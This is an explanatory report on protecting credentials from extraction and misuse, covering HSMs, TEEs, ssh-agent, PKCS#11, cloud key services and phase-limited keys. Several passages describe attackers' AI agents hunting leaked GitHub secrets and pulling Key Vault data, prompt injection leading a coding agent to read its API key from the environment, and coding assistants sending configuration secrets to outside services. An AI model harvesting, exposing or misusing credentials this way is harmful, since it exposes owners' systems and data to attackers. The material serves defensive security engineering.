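# Using credentials without exporting them: hardware security modules, trusted execution environments, secret managers and credential brokers

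## Credentials that can be used but not read

A program usually proves it has permission to make a request by using a credential, such as a key, password or token, that the receiving system accepts. For example, a weather app sends an API key to a forecasting service, a backup script logs in to a database with a password, and a software publisher signs each release with a private key. Most commonly, the program holds its own copy of the credential in a configuration file or in memory, so anyone who takes over the program also gets that copy.

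A stricter arrangement leaves the credential with a separate component, the custodian, which uses it on the program's behalf. For example, the program sends the custodian a document and gets back a signature, but never receives the key. Banks have worked this way for decades with hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that generate, store and use keys internally. Cloud providers rent out the same function as a network service. Brokers, a kind of custodian now common around AI systems, add the password or token to a program's request as they forward it. Secret managers often appear on the same product lists but work quite differently, because they store credentials centrally and hand them to authorised programs.

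*Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets*, published by Microsoft on 5 November 2026, describes how attackers were using AI agents to search GitHub, the code-hosting site, for secrets that developers had left in public code. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command shell, which chooses its own steps towards a goal that a person has set. In one case the agent found a client secret, the password with which an application signs in to Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID. It signed in as that application, and five minutes after the search began it was pulling data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud store for secrets and keys. Its first batch of requests to Key Vault failed because they named the wrong version of the interface. About 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right version and no human help, according to Help Net Security's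 *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an article sponsored by the security vendor GitGuardian. The five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average, as Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out.

Accounts differ on whether this agent ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated penetration testing that appeared on GitHub in July 2026. Microsoft says the attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, and Help Net Security treats the five-minute case as part of that campaign. Microsoft's follow-up of 25 November, *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), again links the framework to searches of public repositories. But Cybersecurity360's *Artex* reports that Microsoft attributed the five-minute case to agentic software in general. ARTEX is the most likely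 tool, since Microsoft names it for the campaign, but its use in this particular run is less certain, and the lesson about credentials is the same either way.

### Returning a value and performing an operation

Azure Key Vault combines a secret manager and a key service. When a program with permission requests a secret, such as a database password, the secret manager returns it as text. To use the key service, the program names a key, chooses a signature algorithm and supplies the hash of a document (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), and the service returns a signature. If the program requests the key itself, it gets only the public half, which can check signatures but not make them. Saying that a credential is kept "in the vault" therefore leaves out whether an intruder with the program's access could read it or only use it.

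The agents in Microsoft's investigation stole Key Vault secrets, storage keys and API keys for AI services, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Each of these is a string that works from anywhere. If the compromised application had been allowed only to sign with a key in the vault, an agent with the same login could still have requested signatures for as long as the login lasted, and some of those signatures might have done serious damage. But once the owner disabled the application, the attacker would have kept the signatures already made and could not have obtained more.

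A secret manager is still useful because it takes passwords out of source code, gives the owner one place to replace them, and can record which program fetched which secret. Microsoft (2026) advises developers who build agents with Copilot Studio to store secrets in Azure Key Vault and refer to them through environment variables, which are named settings kept outside the agent's definition. This stops people from copying a password along with the definition. But when the agent's workflow needs the password, the vault returns it, and the password's safety then depends on whatever received it.

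### Bearer credentials and proof of possession

Not every credential can be turned into a key that only performs operations, because many of the systems that receive credentials accept only a string. These strings are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has a copy. An API key is one, and so was the client secret on GitHub.

In an older leak, Microsoft's AI research division published a link in a public GitHub repository so that outsiders could download image-recognition models. The link itself granted access to Azure Storage, and its permissions were far too broad. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft AI Researchers Leak 38TB of Private Data* reports that anyone with the link could read, overwrite and delete files across the entire storage account, which included backups of employees' computers. The link was posted in July 2020, and in October 2021 its expiry date was extended by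 30 years. The storage service could not tell an invited researcher from a stranger, because either needed only the link.

In proof of possession, the holder of a private key signs fresh data, such as a random number just sent by the receiving system, which checks the signature against the public key. The private key never crosses the network, and a recorded signature can't be reused because the number will be different next time. Logging in to a server over SSH with a key pair is a common example. Because the receiving system needs only a signature, a custodian can do everything the key is needed for without releasing it.

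An application can log in to Entra ID by sending a client secret or by signing a short statement with a private key whose certificate its owner registered beforehand. If the private key is kept inside an HSM, a developer has no string to leave in a repository. After either login, however, Entra ID issues an access token, normally a bearer token valid for about an hour, and the application holds that token itself. An application that logs in by proving it has a private key can therefore still end up holding a bearer credential, although one that expires sooner than a client secret.

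### Extraction and misuse

In this report, the caller is the program that requests an operation from the custodian, and the host is the machine the caller runs on, together with its operating system and administrators. When a coding agent on a developer's laptop asks a signing service to sign a release, the agent is the caller and the laptop is the host.

An export is any operation whose output is the credential itself or something that works equally well in its place. Fetching a password from a secret manager is an obvious example. Signing a storage link like the one above can also be an export. The link consists of a list of permissions, an expiry date and a signature made with the storage account's key. If a custodian guarded the account key perfectly but signed any link a caller submitted, a caller could submit one with full control and a 30-year expiry, and would then have something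 nearly as good as the key. Whether an operation is an export therefore depends on what its output can do elsewhere, not on what the operation is called.

Extraction means that an attacker obtains the credential or an equivalent and can use it elsewhere and later. Misuse means that an attacker makes the custodian perform an operation the owner did not want, without obtaining the credential. For example, a thief who copies a publisher's code-signing key can sign malicious programs on their own computer, unobserved, until customers' machines stop accepting the key. An intruder on the publisher's build server who can only submit files to a signing service must be connected to get them signed, and a properly kept log will list every file. The owner must respond to extraction by replacing the key everywhere that anyone relies on it, and to misuse by cutting off the caller, reviewing the log, and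 undoing what the custodian did.

Making a credential non-exportable removes the attacker's freedom to choose when and where to use it, but does not limit the harm the attacker can do by misusing it in a single permitted operation. The attacker may need only one signature on a malicious update that goes out to every customer, or one payment order for the whole balance of an account.

### What changes when the caller is an AI agent

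People could once reasonably assume that a program given a secret would handle it as its code specified. A backup script reads the database password and passes it to the database connection every night because its code contains no other instruction for handling it. A reviewer can trace the password through the code.

Nobody can review an AI agent in this way, because what it does next depends on its context (all the text in front of the model when it produces its next output), and strangers write some of that text. Prompt injection is text that makes an AI model reading it follow an attacker's instructions, such as a paragraph in a bug report telling the agent to print its settings. Microsoft (2026) studied the risk in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running automatically inside a GitHub project. The agent could open a Linux system file that lists a process's environment variables,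 including the API key the workflow used to access the model. Anthropic has since blocked the agent from reading sensitive files of this type, which closes one route to the key but leaves the key in the environment.

Secrets can also leak without an attacker. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case from the security vendor NordLayer in which an engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for one access token. The same file held production passwords and a login token for the personnel system, and the assistant read all of it in 10 sessions over three weeks. Each time, the contents went to an outside AI service. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so anything in its context has already left the user's machine. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the configuration file,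 the assistant collected every environment variable on the computer instead.

Text that enters the context can also end up on disk. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command. If a developer approves a command permanently, the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of such files on GitHub, containing 2,539 sensitive secrets. It found more in chat transcripts and in the memory files that agents keep between sessions. Scanning tools missed many of these secrets because they look for strings formatted like API keys, and a password typed into a command looks like any other word. Apiiro and NordLayer both sell protection against such leaks, which is a reason for some caution about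 how common the leaks are, though the way they happen is clear.

Leaked secrets are accumulating in code repositories, where attackers' agents are searching. GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before, as reported in Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* (2026). The company also pointed a build of ARTEX, without any secret-scanning tool, at a simulated repository with nine planted credentials. Help Net Security reports that the agent found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated, and that it began looking within 13 seconds even when the prompt never mentioned credentials. One of the eight was a cloud key that the next commit had removed from the code, leaving it only in the project's history. The model declined to use the credentials it found, so the experiment measures only discovery.

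Keeping a secret out of an agent's context is much safer than letting the agent have it and filtering what the agent writes. A filter that searches outgoing text for a password fails if the model spells it backwards or encodes it differently, and an attacker can use an injected instruction to make the model do so. Even if the secret never enters the context, an agent under an attacker's control is still an authorised caller, and the custodian will treat its requests like any others.

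### Where the custodian can sit

How well a custodian protects a credential from extraction depends largely on where the custodian runs. One option is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates code and memory from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. In the table, "yes" means the placement prevents the given party from extracting the credential. Every row except the first assumes that the custodian performs operations with the credential but never exports it.

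| Custodian's place | Hijacked agent | Ordinary user on the host | Host's administrator | Cloud operator | Person with physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same process as the agent | No | Yes | No | No | Only if the machine is off and its disk encrypted |
| Separate process, own user account | Yes, unless it gains administrator rights | Yes | No | No | Only if the machine is off and its disk encrypted |
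| Separate machine | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the same person runs both machines | No, if it hosts the custodian | Yes at the agent's host, no at the custodian's |
| HSM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the module's design holds | Mostly, through tamper resistance |
| TEE on the agent's host | Yes, if the agent runs outside it | Yes | Yes, barring side-channel attacks | Yes, barring side-channel attacks | Doubtful; probes on the memory bus have worked |

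The separate user account in the second row matters because many operating systems let a program inspect the memory of other programs run by the same user. A custodian that shares the agent's account may be hardly safer than one inside the agent. Moving the custodian to another machine shuts out the host's administrator, but it gathers many credentials in one place, and the gateways that hold companies' keys to AI services have attracted thieves. An HSM provides the protection in its row only if the individual key's settings forbid export. A TEE's owner can check remotely which code is running inside it through attestation, a statement that the hardware signs. Attestation does not help if the agent runs inside the TEE with the credential. The TEE then keeps out the administrator, but a hijacked agent is inside with the key, as in the first row of the table.

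The five arrangements in the table protect much less against misuse of the credential than against reading it. In all five, the hijacked agent can submit requests, and so can the host's administrator, who can take over the agent's process or copy its login. With a cloud HSM, the operator cannot read the key but runs the service that decides whose requests reach it.

That login is often the weakest part of the arrangement. In the November intrusion, the application's login to the vault was a client secret, a bearer credential left in public code. Even if every key in the vault had been non-exportable, a stranger with that secret could still have requested operations from anywhere. Microsoft recommends managed identities where a service supports them, as Infobae notes. With a managed identity, Azure confirms the identity of an application running on Azure's own machines, so the developer has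 no login secret to store or lose.

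## Signing with a key that stays inside a daemon, a hardware module or a cloud service

### One signature from request to result

Suppose a coding agent has built a new version of a program and needs the publisher's signature on it. The agent computes the file's 32-byte SHA-256 hash and sends it to the custodian with the name of a key and a signature algorithm. The custodian identifies the caller, from a login or from the local user account that opened the connection, and checks that this caller may sign with this key. It then computes a signature from the hash and the private key, and sends the signature back. A signature made with a 2,048-bit RSA key is 256 bytes long. The agent publishes the signature with the file. A customer's computer hashes the downloaded file and checks the signature with the publisher's public key, without contacting the custodian.

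Because the caller sends a hash, the request is as small for a 10-gigabyte disk image as for a text file, and the file never leaves the caller's machine. But the custodian can't tell a software release from malware, since both arrive as 32 bytes that look random.

Every signature depends on the private key, and a caller may collect a great many of them. Cryptographers therefore judge a signature scheme against an attacker with exactly this access. The attacker knows the public key pk and requests signatures on messages m₁, …, m_q, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. It must then produce a signature σ* on a message m* that it never submitted. Its chance of success is

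Pr[ Verify(pk, m*, σ*) = valid and m* ∉ {m₁, …, m_q} ].

If this chance is negligible for every attacker with a realistic amount of computing power, the scheme is unforgeable under chosen-message attack. This is why a hijacked agent that has lost its access can't make another signature, however many it has collected. It also can't work out the private key from those signatures, because anyone with the key could sign m*.

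Signatures can be forged even when the key stays secret, as the simplest form of RSA shows. The signature on a number m is the remainder when m^d is divided by n, where d is the private exponent. Anyone can check it by raising it to a public exponent e, dividing by n and confirming that the remainder is m. Suppose n = 55, e = 3 and d = 27. The custodian signs 2 as 18 and 3 as 42. The caller multiplies 18 by 42, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 41. This is a valid signature on 6, which the custodian never signed, because 41³ also leaves a remainder of 6. With a full-sized n, the caller would have no way to find d, but the forgery would still work. Practical RSA schemes hash the message and add padding before the exponentiation, which breaks this multiplicative relation between signatures. Some hardware modules still offer the raw operation, without hashing or padding, for old applications,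 and owners should forbid it for signing keys.

The guarantee covers the algorithm as specified. It does not cover a device that leaks its key through timing or power consumption, or the q messages that the attacker chose and already has signatures on.

### Factotum, a credential daemon from 2002

The cheapest place to keep a key is a credential daemon, a background process that holds credentials and answers requests from other processes on the machine. *Security in Plan 9* describes factotum, a daemon that Cox, Grosse and colleagues (2002) built for Plan 9, an operating system from Bell Labs. Earlier versions of Plan 9 compiled the login code into each application and file server, so fixing one login protocol meant rebuilding all of them. Factotum moves that code into a separate process, which other programs communicate with by reading and writing special files. A shared library would also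 have made repairs easier, but a library runs in the memory of the program that uses it, so a faulty or hostile program can reach whatever the library holds.

Cox and colleagues give the example of a mail program that logs in with a protocol called APOP, without the mail program or the mail server handling the password. The server sends a challenge, a string it has not used before. The mail program passes the challenge to the user's factotum, which hashes it together with the user's password and returns the result. The mail program sends that result to the server, where a second factotum holding the same password repeats the computation and compares the results.

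Factotum stores each key as a line of text, such as `proto=apop server=mail.example.com user=ana !password=...`, and treats any attribute that begins with an exclamation mark as secret. A program selects a key by listing the attributes the key must match. Programs can read the public attributes of all keys, but factotum keeps the secret values in its memory, except for keys marked `proto=pass`. Those keys are for services that accept only a plain-text password, so factotum gives the password to the program that requests it.

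Two additions to the Plan 9 kernel protect the daemon's memory. When factotum writes `private` to its control file, no other process can inspect its memory, even one that belongs to the same user. Writing `noswap` stops the kernel from copying that memory to disk. Cox and colleagues acknowledged that an intruder on the machine could still use factotum to log in elsewhere. For keys that guard something like a bank account, they added a `confirm` attribute, which makes the user approve each use in a window. They found no satisfactory defence against someone who restarts the machine with a debugger in place of the kernel while the keys are still in memory.

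### ssh-agent

Factotum took its basic idea from ssh-agent, a daemon that holds the private keys people use to log in to remote machines over SSH. The "agent" in its name has nothing to do with AI. The ssh-agent protocol became a proposed internet standard in May 2026 (Miller, *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol*).

Clients mostly send ssh-agent two kinds of request. A list request returns the public half of every available key, with a comment naming each one. A sign request contains the data to sign and a public key that identifies which private key to use, and ssh-agent returns a signature or a one-byte failure message. The protocol has no request that returns a private key. To load one, a helper program, `ssh-add`, usually reads it from a file and sends it to the daemon. If that file has no passphrase, a hijacked coding agent running under the developer's account can bypass ssh-agent and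 copy the key from the file.

The protocol has no login step. Programs find the daemon through an environment variable that gives the location of its socket, a file-like endpoint for connections on the same machine. Any program that can open the socket can normally request signatures. A coding agent that a developer starts from a terminal inherits both the variable and the user account. Miller describes the design goal as preventing an unprivileged attacker from copying the keys, and accepts that such an attacker may still be able to use them. Without further settings, the design does not protect against this misuse.

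The user can also attach constraints when loading a key. A lifetime constraint makes ssh-agent delete the key after a set number of seconds. This limits how long a caller can use the key, but hardly limits the number of signatures. At 10,000 signatures a second, a one-hour lifetime allows 36 million. A confirmation constraint makes ssh-agent ask the user before each signature. If ssh-agent doesn't recognise a constraint, it must refuse to load the key, so that it never silently drops a restriction. The user can also lock the daemon with a passphrase or delete all its keys with a single request. The daemon should honour that request whatever its other policies, because someone who suspects an intrusion needs to remove the keys quickly.

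### Forwarding and destination constraints

A developer logged in to a build server may need to connect from there to a machine that holds the source code. Copying the private key to the build server would work but would expose the key. With agent forwarding, the build server instead gets its own socket, and the SSH connection carries each request sent to that socket back to ssh-agent on the laptop, where the key stays.

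The build server's administrator can open that socket too, as can an intruder with the same rights. Miller's *SSH agent restriction* calls ssh-agent a frequently exploited target. In the typical attack it describes, an intruder waits for a user to forward a socket, then logs in to other machines with that user's keys. Confirmation prompts have offered limited protection because they couldn't show which machine the login was for. If an attacker sends a request just as the user is making connections, the user will probably approve it. Where possible, it is safer to connect through the build server with SSH's ProxyJump option instead of forwarding the socket, because the build server then only relays encrypted traffic between the laptop and the final machine.

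OpenSSH 8.9, released in 2022, added destination constraints to close a hole that, according to *Restricting SSH agent keys* (Edge, 2022), attacker-controlled servers could exploit. A developer can now load a key that works only from the laptop to the build server, and from there to the code host as the user `git`.

To enforce the rule, ssh-agent needs to verify which server a login is for. Every SSH server has a host key, a key pair that identifies it, and `ssh-add` attaches the public host keys of the permitted machines to the user's key. When the SSH program connects to ssh-agent, it first passes on the server's signature over the session identifier. According to OpenSSH's *PROTOCOL.agent*, ssh-agent verifies that signature, rejects a session identifier it has already recorded, and keeps the link between session and server for as long as the connection lasts. The login request to be signed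 also contains the server's host key. When ssh-agent receives the request, it reads the session identifier, user name and host key from the data and checks them against the rule. If an intruder on the build server obtains a signature for the code host and presents it to a production server, the production server will reject it because the signed data contains another machine's host key.

This works only because ssh-agent receives the complete login request in a format it can parse. If callers sent a hash, as the coding agent did with its release, the daemon would have nothing to compare. A restricted key also can't sign git commits, because they contain no destination. The intruder on the build server can still log in to the code host, since the rule allows it, and can let others do so through the compromised machine. Miller also warns that a malicious intermediate machine can make the forwarding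 path look longer than it was, so the final destination is much better protected than the route.

Two bugs have let keys be added to a daemon without their destination constraints. Before OpenSSH 9.6, ssh-agent applied the constraints only to the first key when a hardware token supplied several at once, according to Tenable's *CVE-2023-51384* (2023). The more serious bug was in the SSH library for the Go programming language, which left the constraints out of the request when a program added a key to a remote daemon. Averlon's *CVE-2026-39832* rates its severity at 9.1 out of 10. The rule that a daemon must refuse unknown constraints did not prevent this, because the daemon never received the constraints.

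### What the host's administrator can read

On Plan 9, once factotum has made its memory private, the machine's owner has no ordinary way to read it. Linux and other Unix-like systems have a far more powerful administrator account, root. On Linux, ssh-agent has the kernel block debuggers, which stops the user's other programs from reading the agent's memory, but root can still attach a debugger or load code into the kernel.

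OpenSSH has kept private keys encrypted in memory since version 8.1, except while it is using them. The encryption key is derived from 16 kilobytes of random data held in the same process. This defends against attacks that leak memory a few bits at a time and with errors, because the attacker must recover all 16 kilobytes without an error. But root can copy the daemon's entire memory, including the random data, and decrypt every key in it.

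If the private key is on a smart card or other hardware token, ssh-agent normally holds only the public key and passes sign requests to the device. Root can then submit requests and capture the PIN as the user types it, but cannot copy the private key. The token adds a smaller risk because its manufacturer supplies the library for communicating with it. If ssh-agent loads that library into its own process, the library's code can read every other key there. Miller suggests running the library in a separate process.

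### Hardware modules and the PKCS#11 attributes

An HSM can generate a key pair internally, so the private key never exists anywhere else. Most HSMs and smart cards share a programming interface called PKCS#11. The caller logs in, has the module generate a key pair, and receives a handle, a number that refers to the private key. To sign data, the caller passes it to the module with the handle and gets back a signature.

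Whether the private key can leave depends on attributes that the module stores with it.

| Attribute | Value for a non-exportable key | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SENSITIVE | True | The module will not reveal the key in plaintext. A caller can switch this on but never off. |
| EXTRACTABLE | False | The module will not release the key even in encrypted form. A caller can change true to false but never back. |
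| ALWAYS_SENSITIVE | True | SENSITIVE has been true since the key's creation. The module sets this itself. |
| NEVER_EXTRACTABLE | True | EXTRACTABLE has been false since the key's creation. The module sets this itself. |

Marking a key SENSITIVE does not by itself keep it inside the module. If the key is also extractable, it can leave the module wrapped (encrypted under another key), and anyone who can decrypt with that other key can then recover it. Owners often want to export keys this way for backups.

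The history attributes help identify keys that could have been copied before they were made non-extractable. An administrator could generate an extractable key, take out a wrapped copy and then set EXTRACTABLE to false. The key would then look non-exportable, and only NEVER_EXTRACTABLE, which would still be false, would show that a copy might exist. Imported keys have both history attributes set to false because the module has no record of where they were before. An auditor who reads the attributes through software on the host has to trust that host, so several makers let the HSM sign a statement about a key's attributes.

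Other attributes limit what a key may do. An owner can let a private key sign but not decrypt, which is worth doing because the two operations can undermine each other. The first version of SSH authenticated users by having them decrypt a challenge, and the second had them sign one. An older edition of OpenSSH's *PROTOCOL.agent* called it unsound to use one key for both and specified separate sets of keys for the two versions.

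PKCS#11 has two roles, the security officer and the user. Only the security officer can initialise the module and set the user's first PIN, but only the user can use the private keys. Larger HSMs add more specialised roles and can require several people to present smart cards together before a sensitive change. For daily signing, the user's PIN is usually stored in a configuration file on the application server so that the server can sign without someone there to type it. Anyone who copies that file can request signatures using any machine that can reach the HSM.

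The device's tamper response is meant to protect the keys if someone steals it. Stronger designs erase the keys when sensors detect an opened case, drilling, or abnormal temperature or voltage.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is similar to an HSM but much smaller, and is built into most business laptops and servers, either as a separate chip or as protected firmware in the main processor. It has little storage, so it normally keeps one storage key inside and stores other keys on the computer's disk, encrypted so that only the same TPM can load them. A thief who copies the disk therefore can't use those keys. The TPM adds almost nothing to the price of the computer and ties a key to one machine, but it signs slowly, and the operating system controls which programs can send it requests.

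### What a FIPS 140 certificate covers

Buyers often rely on certificates under FIPS 140, the US and Canadian government security standard for cryptographic modules. Independent laboratories test the modules. According to Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, organisations usually hope the requirement will give them a boundary that keeps keys away from applications and administrators on the host. Whether a certified module provides that boundary depends on its FIPS 140 security level.

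The current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, defines four security levels. Level 1 requires approved algorithms, correctly implemented, but no physical protection beyond ordinary components. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering, and logins by role. At Level 3, the module must respond when someone opens it and must identify individual operators. At Level 4, it must detect an attack from any direction and have protection against abnormal voltage and temperature.

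A software library can therefore be "FIPS 140-3 validated" and leave its keys in the application's own memory. For example, NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), the US standards agency's public register, lists the Go Cryptographic Module with a Level 1 certificate valid until November 2031. The entry has "N/A" for both physical security and non-invasive security, which covers attacks that measure a device without opening it. The certificate also gives no assurance about keys loaded from outside. Crypto4A (2026), an HSM maker, announced a Level 3 certificate in August and summarised that level as strong physical protection, identity-based logins and secure key management. According to Encryption Consulting, testing against non-invasive attacks is new in FIPS 140-3 and applies at the higher levels, so a buyer concerned about these attacks should check that line of the certificate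 as well as the overall level.

Even Level 3 allows keys to be exported. It regulates how they leave the module, for example in encrypted form, and an owner can fill a Level 3 module with extractable keys. The certificate also doesn't cover whom the owner allows to log in, or software outside the module's boundary.

Validation also applies to one tested configuration, so it doesn't cover a validated library running on an operating system that the laboratory didn't test (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). Hurst also shows how slowly certificates follow new algorithms. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, began offering signatures designed to resist quantum computers in April 2025, and its validated version got a certificate about 19 months later, in November 2026. Of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records that Hurst counted in December 2026, 14 covered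 the new signature algorithm, ML-DSA. Eight of those were for software, leaving six for HSMs.

Certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 moved to NIST's historical list on 21 September 2026, according to *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026). The move was scheduled and doesn't imply that anyone found a new weakness in any module. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* says that agencies may keep buying and using these modules for existing systems. An HSM certified under the older standard protects its keys as well as it did before the move, but it is now harder to justify in a new system that must meet the federal rules.

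### The same signature in AWS KMS and in Vault

AWS KMS is Amazon's cloud key service. Vault, from HashiCorp, is a secret manager that companies often run themselves, and its transit engine performs cryptographic operations with keys that Vault holds. With the hash of the new release in a file called `hash.bin` and an elliptic-curve key called `release`, the two requests are nearly the same:

```
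aws kms sign --key-id alias/release --message-type DIGEST \
    --message fileb://hash.bin --signing-algorithm ECDSA_SHA_256

vault write transit/sign/release prehashed=true \
    hash_algorithm=sha2-256 input=$(base64 < hash.bin)
```

KMS checks whether the policies on the key and the account allow the caller's AWS login to perform `kms:Sign`. Vault checks whether the caller's token allows writing to `transit/sign/release`. Both return a signature that verifies under the same kind of public key. Vault prefixes its signature with the key's version, so the owner can replace the key and still recognise old signatures.

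KMS generates private signing keys in Amazon's HSMs and encrypts them before storing them elsewhere. Only those HSMs can decrypt the keys, and no KMS request returns them. Vault also encrypts its stored keys, but it decrypts them into the memory of an ordinary server process and signs there. The server's administrator can therefore read them, just as root can read the keys in ssh-agent. Vault keys are non-exportable by default, but anyone with permission to change a key's configuration can make it exportable. That change can't be reversed, whereas in PKCS#11 the irreversible change is making a key non-exportable. The commercial edition of Vault can delegate signing to an HSM or a cloud key service.

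The figures below are rough orders of magnitude for common RSA and elliptic-curve keys, and vary with the hardware and the distance to it.

| Custodian | Time per signature | Signatures per second | Who could extract the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ssh-agent | About 1 millisecond or less | Thousands | The host's administrator |
| TPM | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | About ten | Someone who defeats the chip or its firmware |
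| Large network HSM | A few milliseconds | Thousands to tens of thousands | Someone who defeats the module, or holds a backup and the means to decrypt it |
| AWS KMS | Several to tens of milliseconds | Hundreds to about a thousand per account and region, by default | Amazon, if its HSMs' protections fail |
| Vault transit | A few milliseconds | Thousands, depending on the server | The Vault server's administrator, or anyone who can make the key exportable |

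The differences in speed don't matter for a coding agent that signs a few releases a day, so the choice should be based on the last column. But a KMS quota or a slow TPM could hold up a web server that signs once for every new visitor.

### Why passwords and API keys need different treatment

The custodians above can't protect a bearer credential in the same way, because the receiving system needs the string itself. A server normally hashes the password it receives and compares it with a stored hash, and it checks an API key similarly. Factotum therefore releases its `proto=pass` passwords, although it is designed to keep every other secret inside.

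A shared secret doesn't always have to be sent. In APOP, the password stays with the two factotums because the server holds a copy and can repeat the client's computation. AWS uses a similar method for its own logins. The caller uses a secret key to compute a code over each request, and Amazon recomputes it. A custodian can produce these codes, as well as signatures, without exporting the secret. However, anyone who steals the receiving system's copy of the secret could impersonate the user, which a stolen public key wouldn't allow.

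Whoever runs the receiving system chooses between these methods. An owner who puts an API key into even the best HSM still has to take it out to use it, unless the custodian itself connects to the service. GitHub accepts both kinds of credential, but for different jobs. A coding agent can push its changes over SSH with a key that never leaves ssh-agent. To open a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to accept those changes, the agent has to call GitHub's API with a token.

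## Unwrapping keys for successive phases of a job

A custodian can sign for a caller with little overhead because the hash and signature are small. Encrypted files are harder to handle this way because something has to decrypt every byte. A program that needs a 10-gigabyte database can't send it to AWS KMS, which accepts at most 4,096 bytes of data in an encryption request. Even without that limit, moving the file to the key service and back would be slow.

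### Envelope encryption

Envelope encryption avoids the problem by using two keys. The program encrypts the data with a data key, and the custodian wraps the data key with a key-encryption key that it never releases. If M is the data, D the data key and K the key-encryption key, the owner stores

C = Enc_D(M) and W = Wrap_K(D)

next to each other, often in one file. To read the data, the program sends W to the custodian, which recovers D. W is usually no longer than a few hundred bytes, however large C is. A thief who copies the disk gets both C and W but can open neither without the custodian.

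The second layer also makes K easier to replace. The custodian unwraps D with the old K and wraps it again with the new one, without re-encrypting the 10 gigabytes. An owner can also wrap the same data key several times for different users. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a protocol that lets AI agents have operations performed with a secret they don't hold, uses this arrangement for the custodian's own storage. One key encrypts everything the custodian stores, and each device the user can approve requests with has a wrapping key for its own copy of that key, so adding a device requires adding only one wrapped copy.

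Replacing K does not help if someone has already copied D, because D still decrypts C. The owner must then re-encrypt the data with a new data key. Yu and colleagues draw the same distinction for stored credentials. Wrapping an old password with a new key does not stop a thief who already knows the password.

### A handle or the plaintext key

An HSM can unwrap a data key into its own memory. The caller sends W with the handle of K, and the module decrypts W, stores D as a new key and returns a handle to it. The documentation for CloudHSM, AWS's HSM rental service, shows the `key unwrap` command doing this for a 16-byte AES key. The output, also shown in AWS's *buka kunci aes-gcm*, contains a key reference, a list of attributes and a three-byte check value for telling keys apart, but not the key itself. To decrypt data, the caller has to send it to the HSM with the handle.

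AWS KMS normally gives the caller the data key itself. When a program calls GenerateDataKey, KMS creates a data key and returns two copies, one in plaintext and one wrapped under K. The program encrypts its file with the plaintext copy, which it should then erase, and stores the wrapped copy. To read the file later, it sends the wrapped copy in a Decrypt request, and KMS returns the plaintext data key.

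KMS therefore never exports K, but it returns D with every successful Decrypt call. A hijacked caller can keep D and use it on another machine. The log records that the caller obtained D, but not where it used the key or how often. If the owner disables the caller's login, the caller can't unwrap any more keys, but it can still open C with D.

Developers accept this risk for speed. An ordinary processor can decrypt 10 gigabytes in seconds if it has the key, while sending the same data through an HSM may take far longer. A handle is more practical for small, valuable records, such as card numbers that a program looks up one at a time.

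A handle does not guarantee that the key will stay in the HSM. The new key in AWS's example has `extractable` set to true, so a caller may be able to take it out again by wrapping it under another key.

### One key for each phase

If a caller must receive a data key, the owner can limit the loss by using each key to encrypt less data. Suppose an AI agent processes insurance claims overnight in three phases. In phase 1 it reads claimants' medical letters and writes short extracts, in phase 2 it drafts a decision from each extract, and in phase 3 it prepares payments using bank details. The letters, extracts and bank details are in separate files, encrypted with phase keys P1, P2 and P3 respectively. A prompt injection carried over from a letter into its extract gives an attacker control of the agent during phase 2. The attacker can read the agent's memory and has copies of all the encrypted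 files.

The attacker's access depends on how the owner chose the keys. The custodian could generate three independent random keys and release each one when its phase starts. It could instead release only the first key, P1, and let the agent compute P2 = H(P1) and P3 = H(P2), where H is a one-way function (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) such as SHA-256. Or the owner could use one key for all three phases.

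| Phase keys | Medical letters (phase 1) | Extracts (phase 2) | Bank details (phase 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Derived forward with H | Closed | Open | Open |
| One shared key | Open | Open | Open |

With forward derivation, an attacker who has P2 can also read phase 3 by applying H to P2, as the agent would. But the agent contacts the custodian only once, which suits a machine that works without a connection, or one that encrypts its logs so that a later intruder can't read the earlier entries. An owner can also derive the keys in reverse, starting from a random P3, with P2 = H(P3) and P1 = H(P2). An intruder in phase 2 can then read phase 1 but not phase 3, which is reasonable if each phase needs the files from all the phases before it.

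The custodian can get the protection in the first row while storing only one master secret S, rather than a separate key for every phase. It computes each phase key as P_i = HMAC(S, i), where HMAC is a standard keyed hash. Because S never leaves the custodian, a caller with P2 can't compute P1 or P3.

The medical letters stay protected only if the agent erased P1 before the attacker arrived and the custodian refuses to unwrap it again. The agent must have erased every copy, including any in swap files, crash dumps or its saved transcripts. If the custodian had kept P1 and given the agent only a handle to it, the custodian could have deleted the key without relying on the agent. Even with every copy of P1 erased, the letters can leak if the agent carries over its context from phase 1, which contains them as plain text. The owner should therefore start phase 2 as a new process with an empty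 context, and give it only the extracts.

The bank details stay secret only if the attacker can't compute P3 from anything they hold and has lost control of the agent before the custodian releases P3. An attacker who still controls the agent in phase 3 will receive the key when the agent does. Running phase 3 in a new process helps here too, provided the decisions passed on from phase 2 don't contain the injection.

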